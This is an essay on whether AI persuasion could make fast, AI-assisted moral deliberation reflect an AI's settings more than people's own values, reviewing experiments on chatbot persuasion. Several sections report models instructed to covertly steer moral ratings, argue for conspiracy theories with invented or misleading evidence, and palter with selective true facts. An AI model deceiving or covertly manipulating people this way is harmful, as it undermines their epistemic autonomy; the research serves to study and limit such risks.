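# AI persuasion as a danger in speeding up human moral deliberation

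## Moral deliberation and the proposal to speed it up with AI

Moral deliberation is the weighing of reasons, cases and experiences, alone or with others, to settle a moral view. A family deliberates when it argues over whether to move a grandparent into a care home, and a parliament does so when it debates euthanasia. Deliberation is usually slow. Since about 2018 several philosophers have proposed that humanity as a whole should deliberate about its values before it makes irreversible decisions, and some now expect AI to finish much of that work in months or even weeks. This would be compressed deliberation, meaning moral deliberation that takes much less calendar time because AI supplies arguments, evidence or summaries. But a system that can supply arguments can also change minds, and whoever sets it up can choose the direction. The danger is AI-authored reflection, in which the AI's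 settings explain the conclusion better than the deliberators' own values and reasoning do.

### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers mostly work by a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it starts from considered judgements, the ones a person makes when reasonably well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for general principles that explain those judgements and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one of them, and keeps adjusting until they fit.

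Suppose a woman believes that the law should punish anyone who causes an animal serious pain without a good reason. She thinks a man who beats his dog deserves a fine, but she sees nothing wrong with buying cheap eggs until she learns how much pain the hens live in. By her principle, the law should punish the egg farm too. She could respond in several ways, each of which would put pressure on something else she believes. She could change her mind about the eggs. She could narrow the principle to pets, but then she would have to explain why a dog's pain matters and a hen's does not. Or she could decide that cheap food is a good enough reason, but then she would have to ask what other harms low prices justify.

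A person reaches what philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium when she changes only what she must to make her principle fit her first judgements. The wide version, which Rawls favoured, requires her to consider every principle she might plausibly accept, with all the relevant arguments for it. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this fully. AI appeals here because it could lay out dozens of rival principles, and the standard objections to each, in an afternoon.

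In this method, a principle influences the result only once the deliberator accepts it, so the result depends on her own judgements. This protects her from being told what to conclude, but it also means that anything able to shift her judgements shifts the result. Even a calm, disinterested person who believes she is well informed may have heard only one side.

### From ten thousand years to a few months

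In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), a podcast interview, the philosopher Will MacAskill described the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity works out its values before taking irreversible decisions such as settling other star systems. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, collected this and similar passages, including one from a second 2018 interview in which MacAskill suggested the period might last a million years. Part of MacAskill's reasoning was that Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics seriously, still defended slavery, so people today are probably making similarly serious mistakes. He also reasoned that 10,000 years is a small part of humanity's future if it may last for billions of years.

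Even then, MacAskill wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while humans kept the judgement of right and wrong or handed it over gradually, over a very long time. He thought that telling obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it was "quite a reckless thing to do".

By 2026 the expected length of the long reflection had fallen sharply. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill wrote that, with the amount of thinking superintelligence could supply, reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time". Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that people in the field take weeks or months seriously, though he denies that AI can speed up every part of the process. The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* argues that, as computing gets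 cheaper and AI gets better, AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. It also argues that the stakes justify the effort, because a civilization that had spread to the stars a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with it, and one that left today might take factory farming.

In an early illustration, MacAskill imagined ten billion people reflecting for 10,000 years, which comes to 100 trillion person-years. In six months, the same people could contribute at most 5 billion person-years, or one 20,000th as much. Nobody has shown that reflection needs 100 trillion person-years, but if it needs anything close to that, AI would do nearly all of the thinking in the six-month version.

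In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made a more radical proposal that would remove the debate altogether. He proposed that a very advanced AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and should act where those idealized wishes agree. The problem of persuasion arises instead when people still deliberate and the AI talks with them.

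### AI moral advisers

An AI moral adviser is an AI system used for advice on what is right or wrong. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, argued for one by citing ordinary failures. A person who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the bin will go. A shopper who cares about hens has no time at the shelf to find out which eggs are truly free-range. People also fail to apply principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of committed egalitarians, and sometimes they know what they ought to do but lack the will to do it. Software that gathered the facts, applied the user's own criteria and ranked the options would deal with many of these failures, though it is less clear how advice would cure weakness of will.

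Giubilini and Savulescu base their AI adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact, takes no side, feels no passion and never contradicts himself. In their version, the user supplies the moral criteria. The advice is therefore conditional (if these are your principles, then you ought to go to that restaurant), and they argue that this is why the adviser would respect and even strengthen the user's moral autonomy. They also see a use for advice that strikes the user as wrong. Someone who asks for strictly impartial, utilitarian advice may be told that she should give away most of her income. She then has to become more generous, soften the principle or drop utilitarianism. This process is reflective equilibrium, with the machine supplying the difficult case.

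Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, want AI to help correct ignorance, confusion and bias in moral judgement, and they use the allocation of kidneys for transplant as a test case. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, suggest that AI advisers might offer moral perspectives that no human has thought of. They point to professional Go players, whose play improved after they watched how AI systems approached the game.

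This defence is hard to apply to deliberation because it relies on the user's criteria, and people deliberate largely because their criteria are not yet settled. Giubilini and Savulescu know that most people have no explicit moral theory. They suggest that their adviser could question the user and derive rules from the answers, that a panel of moral experts could install "moral filters" to block advice to kill or steal, and that ideally the system would act as a moral adviser "and perhaps even persuader". These additions may all be sensible, but with each one, whoever designs the questions, filters or persuasion partly determines the user's criteria. An adviser on how much a hen's suffering should count cannot take the user's goal as given, as an app that finds a vegetarian restaurant does.

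### Persuasion, manipulation, deference

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs or attitudes through communication, whether by good or bad means. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. A manipulator might play on a known bias or misrepresent the facts, for instance. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is one form of manipulation, but a person can manipulate without deceiving, as when someone plays on a friend's guilt.

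El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. They also note that rational persuasion can cause harm when information is missing. For example, a person may have excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but not know about the child's allergy. Similarly, an adviser on a moral question can offer only true facts and valid reasoning and still give people a lopsided picture by leaving out half of the considerations.

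Deference is adopting a view because an adviser holds it rather than because one understands the reasons for it. In an example from Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, two friends are deciding whether to go for a walk. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, she forms the same belief from what she sees. Deference is often sensible, as when a physicist tells us that there are more than four phases of matter, an example from *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026). Hardly anyone checks such a claim. Moral deference looks worse. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong solely because a priest or an ethics professor said so seems to be missing something, and philosophers have complained that such deference stunts moral growth and is inauthentic. In practice,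 deference and understanding mix, since people can weigh an adviser's reasons and also partly trust the adviser.

People may defer to an adviser even when it is not trying to persuade them, and some apparently do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes users who appear to return repeatedly for moral verdicts on their partners and accept the verdicts without reasoning of their own. These descriptions come from summaries of grouped conversations, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

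Manipulation and deference both put at risk epistemic autonomy, which is forming and revising one's beliefs by assessing reasons for oneself. Manipulation interferes with that assessment, while a person who defers skips it. But autonomy does not require thinking alone. Sonja needed Rahij to point, but she still judged the weather for herself.

### A thousand citizens and one weekend

Suppose a country asks 1,000 citizens to decide how much animal suffering should count in its law. Under the original plan, they would meet over a year to hear from farmers, vets, slaughterhouse workers, campaigners and philosophers and argue with one another, and between meetings they would go home to talk it over or visit a farm. The government is in a hurry, so it replaces the year with a weekend. Before voting on Sunday evening, each citizen talks with the same AI adviser, which explains the evidence on animal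 pain, sets out the arguments, answers objections and summarizes what other citizens think.

A weekend of deliberation with an AI might convey as much information as a year of deliberation among people, but participants would hear one speaker instead of dozens and have no time between sessions for second thoughts. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) also raises the worry that a consensus produced by AI without human deliberation may lack the civic learning that makes an agreement valuable and ultimately binding.

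The example also helps explain the two measures researchers use most in this field. Suppose that on Saturday morning each citizen rates how much animal suffering should count, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (as much as human suffering). The average is 48, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, is 20. By Sunday the average is 54. A standardized effect is the change divided by the standard deviation, here 6 / 20 = 0.3, and Cohen's d is one version of it. This lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

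A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If the ratings follow a bell curve and everyone above 50 votes for a strict law, the same shift raises support from 46 to 58 per cent, a gain of 12 percentage points (and a relative increase of about a quarter). An effect of 0.3, which researchers often call small, turns a minority into a majority here. Durability is how much of a change remains at a later measurement. If the average a month later is 51, half of the change has lasted.

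### The argument

The worry about compressed deliberation can now take the form of an argument.

1. Compressed deliberation saves time by letting AI supply the arguments, evidence and summaries that people would otherwise find for themselves or hear from one another.
2. Conversation with an AI changes people's views quickly, and much of the change lasts.
3. The direction of the change depends on how someone set up the AI.
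4. People often cannot tell that the AI is pushing them, or which way.
5. So the conclusion of a compressed deliberation may reflect the AI's settings more than the deliberators' own values and reasoning.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, but it limits the argument. If the citizens spent their weekend arguing with one another and used AI only to translate and take notes, they would save less time and mostly escape the problem.

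The best-known evidence that AI can change beliefs quickly and durably is an experiment in which short exchanges with a chatbot cut belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent. The reduction had not changed significantly two months later. But conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can refute, so separate experiments are needed to show that moral views change in the same way.

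One of those experiments also shows how easy it is to give a chatbot a hidden direction. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers instructed a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" and gave it the participant's rating of an immoral act on a scale from 1 to 9. The chatbot was to push ratings below 5 up, ratings above 5 down, and ratings of exactly 5 in a random direction, without stating the direction. So a rule about the participant's starting point fixed the conclusion, and the chatbot looked for considerations to support it. Hiding the direction does not prove that participants failed to notice it, so premise 4 needs separate evidence.

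One objection is that everybody gets their moral arguments from somewhere, and the citizens in the year-long version would have listened to lobbyists. This is true and compatible with the argument. A farmer and an animal-rights campaigner lean in different directions, and the citizens know what each of them wants, whereas one AI adviser with a single setting leans the same way in 1,000 conversations.

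A citizen persuaded by good reasons has often simply learned something, whoever chose the reasons. But on a question like the legal weight of animal suffering, there are respectable reasons for several answers, and an AI set to argue for any one answer could find enough of them to make its case. A citizen might weigh every reason carefully, accept only the good ones, and still vote for the answer the AI was set to argue for.

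## How a short conversation with an AI changes a belief

The claim that AI can change views quickly, and that much of the change lasts, rests mostly on one kind of experiment. A person rates a statement, talks with a chatbot for around ten minutes and then rates the statement again. Tens of thousands of people have taken part, and researchers have begun to work out why the conversations change people's views.

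### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model turned each description into a short statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers continued only with people who rated their statement at least 50. The original paper counted 2,190 such believers across two experiments.

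In the first experiment, 60 per cent of the believers, picked at random, discussed their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers gave the AI the participant's explanation and rating and told it to "very effectively persuade" the participant out of the belief. So if someone cited the way the towers fell as evidence that the American government had staged the 11 September attacks, the AI could answer that point. The conversation had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and all the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

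The other 40 per cent, the control group, had a similar conversation with the AI about a neutral topic. A control group is needed because people who rate an extreme belief twice tend to give a more moderate rating the second time, even if nothing has persuaded them. Belief in the control group fell by about 1 per cent.

Among people who discussed their theory, belief fell by 21 per cent, which was 16.8 points more than in the control group and a standardized effect of 1.15. In the second experiment, which asked for the theories in a slightly different way, the gap was 12.3 points, a standardized effect of 0.79. Both effects are much larger than the 0.3 in the citizens' weekend example. One reason may be that everyone started at 50 or above, so their answers were less spread out than a whole population's would be. A standardized effect is the difference divided by that spread, so a smaller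 spread makes it larger.

The 20 per cent figure is the drop in participants' average confidence in their theory. The Conversation's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theory rabbit holes?* misreported it as the share of participants who believed less afterwards. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended up with confidence below 50 out of 100, against 2 per cent of the control group, so nearly three-quarters still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made a similar point in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. He also argued that the conversation doesn't remove the longings that draw people to conspiracy theories.

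The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found that belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original view, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the AI's claims and found one misleading and none false. So this first body of evidence concerns an AI that argued for true conclusions with true claims.

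### The correction

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper it had published, a notice that tells readers about a possible problem while the journal looks into it (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2026). Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the manuscript and the published analysis had applied different rules about which participants to keep, and that a code-merging error had added rows that did not belong in the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

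In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. This is more reassuring than a reanalysis, because mistakes in the original data cannot affect results from new participants.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected tables to the paper's public data archive on 29 September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people with complete ratings, down from 2,190. The abstract in the archive still gives a drop in belief of about 20 per cent that remained two months later. The more precise figures above come from the original article and may differ slightly from the corrected ones.

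Other experiments have found similar effects on other conspiracy theories. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,224 Americans. Belief fell substantially, and participants who began with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. This second result matters for moral deliberation because the AI argued about facts, yet attitudes towards a group of people also shifted. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two further experiments, run after the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, in which a chatbot countered theories that were only days or weeks old.

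### Why it works

A short conversation with an AI might change a belief for several reasons, and each would mean something different for deliberation. The AI may give people good evidence they had not seen before. People may defer to it because they think a machine is impartial. Or a patient, friendly conversation may make them less critical.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by removing one possible cause at a time. In their main experiment, 1,290 believers each had one of eight versions of the conversation. One version repeated the 2024 set-up. In two others, the researchers told the AI either to inform rather than persuade, or to keep its messages short, which roughly halved their length. In another two, they told participants beforehand either that the AI would try to change their minds or that they were about to debate it. Two versions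 changed only how the researchers measured belief. In the last, the AI had to persuade people without evidence, counter-arguments or reasoning, though it could still tell them that the theory was false.

The conversation became much less effective only when the AI was not allowed to use counter-evidence. In the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, the researchers reported no effect without counter-evidence, while the newer abstract reports a substantially smaller one. A second experiment replaced the dialogue with a single message tailored to the participant's theory, and the effect remained. It also seems to matter little whether people think they are hearing from a machine. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the effect persists when people think the AI is human.

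This is good news for anyone who feared that AI persuades by charm. People who held a strange belief listened to evidence and became less sure, as a reasonable person should. But if, as the single-message result suggests, a tailored message can change beliefs about as much as a conversation, an organizer cannot make compressed deliberation safe just by replacing the chatbot with a personal written briefing for each citizen.

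In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI wanted to change their minds did not protect them. Such a warning may help on political questions, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on policy issues that ran in the United Kingdom in July 2026, found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. The results may differ because the speaker's motive matters little when a claim is checkable, such as whether jet fuel burns hot enough to weaken steel. On a question of policy, a listener who knows that an adviser has taken a side has good reason to wonder what the adviser has left out. Moral questions are usually more like policy questions than checkable factual ones.

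### The number of claims

Evidence can persuade people because it is good or because there is a lot of it. Much of the research on political persuasion suggests that the amount is what persuades them.

In an earlier set of survey experiments, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. Two factors that made the AI more persuasive were information density, meaning how many facts and claims it fits into the conversation, and post-training, in which developers shape how a model responds after it has learned from a large body of text. Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy, which CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* summarizes as chatbots making less accurate claims the harder they try to persuade.

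Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked whether skilled people could persuade as well as an AI. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured every effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

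Ordinary crowd workers shifted people's views by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament shifted them by 7.2. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points after choosing their own issues and doing about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters'. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's. Across these experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

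The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. A debater wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, whereas the unconstrained AI produced 294 words in under a second. The constraint reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. At the faster pace, a reader met a new claim roughly every 23 seconds.

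Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. These are correlations across only 13 groups, though the experiment that slowed the AI down gave a consistent result.

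Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade better, but they cannot tell from their data which is right. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The difference matters for moral deliberation. In the first two cases, people respond to the content of an argument and can later say which one persuaded them. In the third, they judge the case by its length instead of its merits, and an AI can make a long case for almost anything.

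Suppose one of the citizens deciding on animal suffering hears an AI make 37 claims in favour of a strict law. If she remembers three that convinced her and can explain them, her view seems to be her own. If she can't recall any particular claim but feels that the case must have some merit, she has come close to deferring to the AI, even though it gave her only reasons.

The same research shows that AI persuasion can change behaviour as well as opinion. In another of the experiments, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to get participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers. The sum is small, but it was the participants' own money, and giving to charity is as close as these experiments come to a moral act.

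### Arguing for either side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Starting with unsure people was important because if the researchers had sent believers to one side and sceptics to the other, any difference between the groups might have come from the people rather than the arguments.

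The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The fourth gave each participant one of four newer models and explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence. The table shows how far belief moved, in points out of 100, in the direction the AI argued. The last column covers conversations in which the AI argued for the theory, and gives the share of its claims that an automated fact-check rated false.

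| AI model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

With no instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it, though the theories were overwhelmingly false. People did not notice that they were getting a worse case. In the first experiment, they rated the AI about equally unbiased whichever side it took, and their trust in AI rose more after it had argued for the theory. Across all the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, overall ratings slightly favoured the AI that argued against the theory. This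 is some support for the premise that people often cannot tell that an AI is pushing them, at least when it takes the side they already lean towards.

Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. People were also more careful in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and estimated how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguing for it raised that share by at most 9 points, whichever model was used. So citizens who had to defend their view in public might resist a bad argument better than those who vote by secret ballot, though nobody has tested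 this.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its success in debunking them roughly intact. The drop was partly because the AI did not argue for the theory in 15 per cent of these conversations, and often argued against it as it set out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64 per cent as persuasive as the standard model.

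But 64 per cent is still a lot. An AI can lead people to a false conclusion with true statements if it picks suggestive facts and leaves out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. For instance, governments have released chemicals over populated areas in secret experiments, and aircraft leave white trails in the sky. Neither fact is evidence that the trails are chemical sprays, but someone who hears one straight after the other may conclude that they are.

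Requiring an AI to be accurate limits its ability to promote conspiracy theories, partly because most of them are false and an AI that sticks to the facts soon runs out of arguments for them. On a moral question, such as how much a hen's suffering should count, it could keep arguing without saying anything false, and no fact-checker could mark its conclusion wrong. An accuracy rule would probably remove the worst arguments but do little to stop the AI from choosing good arguments that mostly favor one side.

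By contrast, GPT-5.2, also from OpenAI, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21 per cent of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the rest. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people who talked to it. This is welcome with conspiracy theories, but it also means that the model's developer, rather than the person who wrote the instructions, had effectively decided which side the AI would take. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if every campaign has access to the same persuasive AI, influence may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. The same would apply if every deliberating citizen consulted the same few models.

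### What a correction can undo

At the end of these experiments, an AI told the participants it had misled that its claims were false and rebutted them. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. One participant, who was unsure whether the government used chemical trails to control behaviour, first rated the idea at 49. The rating rose to 99 after the AI argued for the idea with invented evidence, and fell to 10 after the correction.

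Costello and colleagues find this encouraging, which it is for false beliefs, but it is more worrying as a picture of how people deliberate. In one sitting, this person went from unsure to nearly certain to nearly certain of the opposite, agreeing each time with the AI's latest argument. It would be odd to call any of those ratings the person's considered judgement in the sense that reflective equilibrium needs. The last rating is closest to the truth, but we know that from the evidence about aircraft trails, not from how the person reached it.

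The correction had other advantages that a moral deliberation might lack. People received it immediately, learned from it that the AI had misled them, and saw specific false claims rebutted. If an adviser had made only true claims about hens and left out the farmers' side, there would be no false claims to rebut. Someone would have to notice the omission, and the correction would have to supply the farmers' side.

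### How long the change lasts

The conspiracy experiments suggest that belief change can last for months, but changes in political attitudes fade much faster. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (Vanguard, 2025) reports on experiments with voters in several countries. In the United States, a chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and in Canada and Poland chatbots shifted opposition supporters by up to 10 points. A month later, about half of the effect remained in Britain and about a third in the United States.

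Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views once more. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

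Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in policy views because people meet different influences after the conversation. A conspiracy believer who learns that his main piece of evidence is false may never meet a reason to believe the theory again. A voter who hears a good argument for a policy goes back to her newspapers, colleagues and party, who may pull her towards her old view every day. This explanation is a guess, and differences between the participants or the time intervals could also account for the pattern. If it is right, changes in moral views could last or fade, depending on how much a person's judgement rests on a fact she has just learned and how much on the people around her.

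### Reaching people

Survey participants are paid to talk to an AI, but in ordinary life it would have to get people to talk to it before it could persuade them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) therefore considers both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, which reports on experiments by Zhongren Chen of Yale University and colleagues, concludes that real-life persuasion is currently limited by the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to engage with a political chatbot.

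A firm that works for Democratic campaigns told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations with voters, or about 1.2 conversations for every 100 texts. If each text had gone to a different person, and each conversation had moved a voter by a third of a standard deviation, the average shift among everyone who got a text would be 0.004 standard deviations, which is too small to notice.

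Hackenburg and colleagues list other barriers. Platforms check who is using them, and people pay little attention to most messages. Messages also differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so a mediocre message seen by millions may have more effect than a brilliant one that hardly anyone reads. People may also learn to dismiss arguments they recognize as coming from an AI, although labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive.

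A field experiment from November 2026 tested persuasion on 3,160 people over eight weeks. Covert persuasion moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. The researchers infer that survey experiments, in which people sit down and talk with a persuasive AI, overstate the risk to democracies.

The citizens in the example have ratings that average 48, with a standard deviation of 20. The stealth effect would raise their average by 0.7 points and support for a strict law from 46 to about 47 per cent, enough to change the result of only a very close vote. The overt conversation would raise the average by 7.2 points and support to about 60 per cent, turning a minority into a clear majority.

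### People who choose the conversation

The researchers' inference seems right for a propagandist, who has to reach people who never asked to hear from him. It does not apply to people who choose to reflect with an AI, because they are already willing to listen. Every citizen at the weekend assembly talks attentively to the adviser, because that is what the weekend is for. For them the relevant number is much closer to 0.36 than to 0.034.

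The overt condition may be safer, because people who know that an AI is trying to persuade them can allow for it. The British experiment on disclosure suggests that this helps. But citizens at an assembly may know only that their adviser is an AI, not that it is biased toward one side, and the people who set it up may not know that either. The citizens would then give it the attention people give in an overt conversation, without the warning that should come with one. The people who talked to the supposedly neutral ethics coach described earlier were in much the same position.

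People who seek out an AI to help them reflect may also differ from people who answer surveys for money, and a difference in trust would probably matter. Across the four experiments in which an AI argued for or against conspiracy theories, people who reported more trust in AI changed their beliefs more, whichever side the AI argued. Someone who asks an AI for moral advice presumably trusts it more than most people do. But frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less than others, so experience may offer some protection. None of the experiments recruited people who had come to an AI for help in working out what they think, so we can't tell from them how these two effects balance out.

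Political attitudes fade, so a view planted by an AI may be mostly gone by the following year. A year-long deliberation gives it many chances to wear off before anyone votes, but in a weekend deliberation the vote comes a few hours after the conversation, when the effect is close to its largest. If the citizens moved as the participants in the policy experiments did, they would vote with the full 12.9-point shift, and only 1.9 points of it would remain some months later. By then the law would be in force, and if the question had been whether to settle other star systems, the ships might already have left.

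## How a short conversation with an AI changes a moral judgement

No evidence can settle whether killing one person to save five is wrong. This might make moral judgements harder for an AI to change than factual beliefs, or easier, since nobody can prove the AI wrong. Researchers began testing this within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Most have found that an AI's advice or arguments change many people's moral judgements straight away. There is less evidence that the changes last.

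### Advice on the trolley problem

One of the earliest experiments used two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger.

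Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers kept three answers of each kind, showed each of 1,851 Americans one of the six, and then asked for that person's own judgement. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

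Among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 per cent approved of pushing the stranger after advice in favour, compared with 25 per cent after advice against. The advice also changed judgements about the switch, and it had about the same effect whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to the moral advisor.

These results come from only 767 people, because the researchers excluded the 59 per cent of the sample who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, but it would exaggerate the effect if people who follow advice also remember it better.

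The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that people do not notice an AI's influence on them. Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have had much the same views before reading it. Yet the judgements people said they would have made without advice still differed according to which advice they had read, and in three of four comparisons the gap was no smaller than in their actual judgements. Participants were more willing to believe that the advice had swayed others, as only 67 per cent thought the other participants would have made the same judgement without it.

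*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a replication with 1,269 people that found a similar gap on the bridge dilemma, 70 per cent compared with 27 per cent. Giving only the recommendation, without arguments, made no significant difference, so readers may not have weighed the reasons at all.

An attempt to repeat the experiment in Japan only partly succeeded. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a group that received no advice, in which 50.5 per cent approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5 per cent approved of pushing the man. Advice changed judgements about the switch but had no significant effect on the bridge dilemma. Ikeda suggests that the null result was found only because of the no-advice group. This seems wrong, because the analysis also included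 people who read advice for pushing and people who read advice against it. With roughly 100 people in each group, a gap as wide as the one in the American experiment would have been obvious without the no-advice group.

Ikeda also suggests that Japanese people may resist being argued out of their horror at pushing a man to his death. A later Japanese experiment makes this less likely. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people, some aged 19 to 28 and others 65 to 83, to judge the switch and bridge dilemmas. Each person then watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing against the answer they had just given, read the text aloud and judged again. Their judgements reversed in 32 per cent of cases on the switch dilemma and 37 per cent on the bridge dilemma. Arguments against a person's own answer may work where general advice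 fails. But the study had no group that judged twice without seeing a counterargument, so some people might have changed their answers anyway. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer before presenting the counterargument, which some may have taken as a hint to reconsider.

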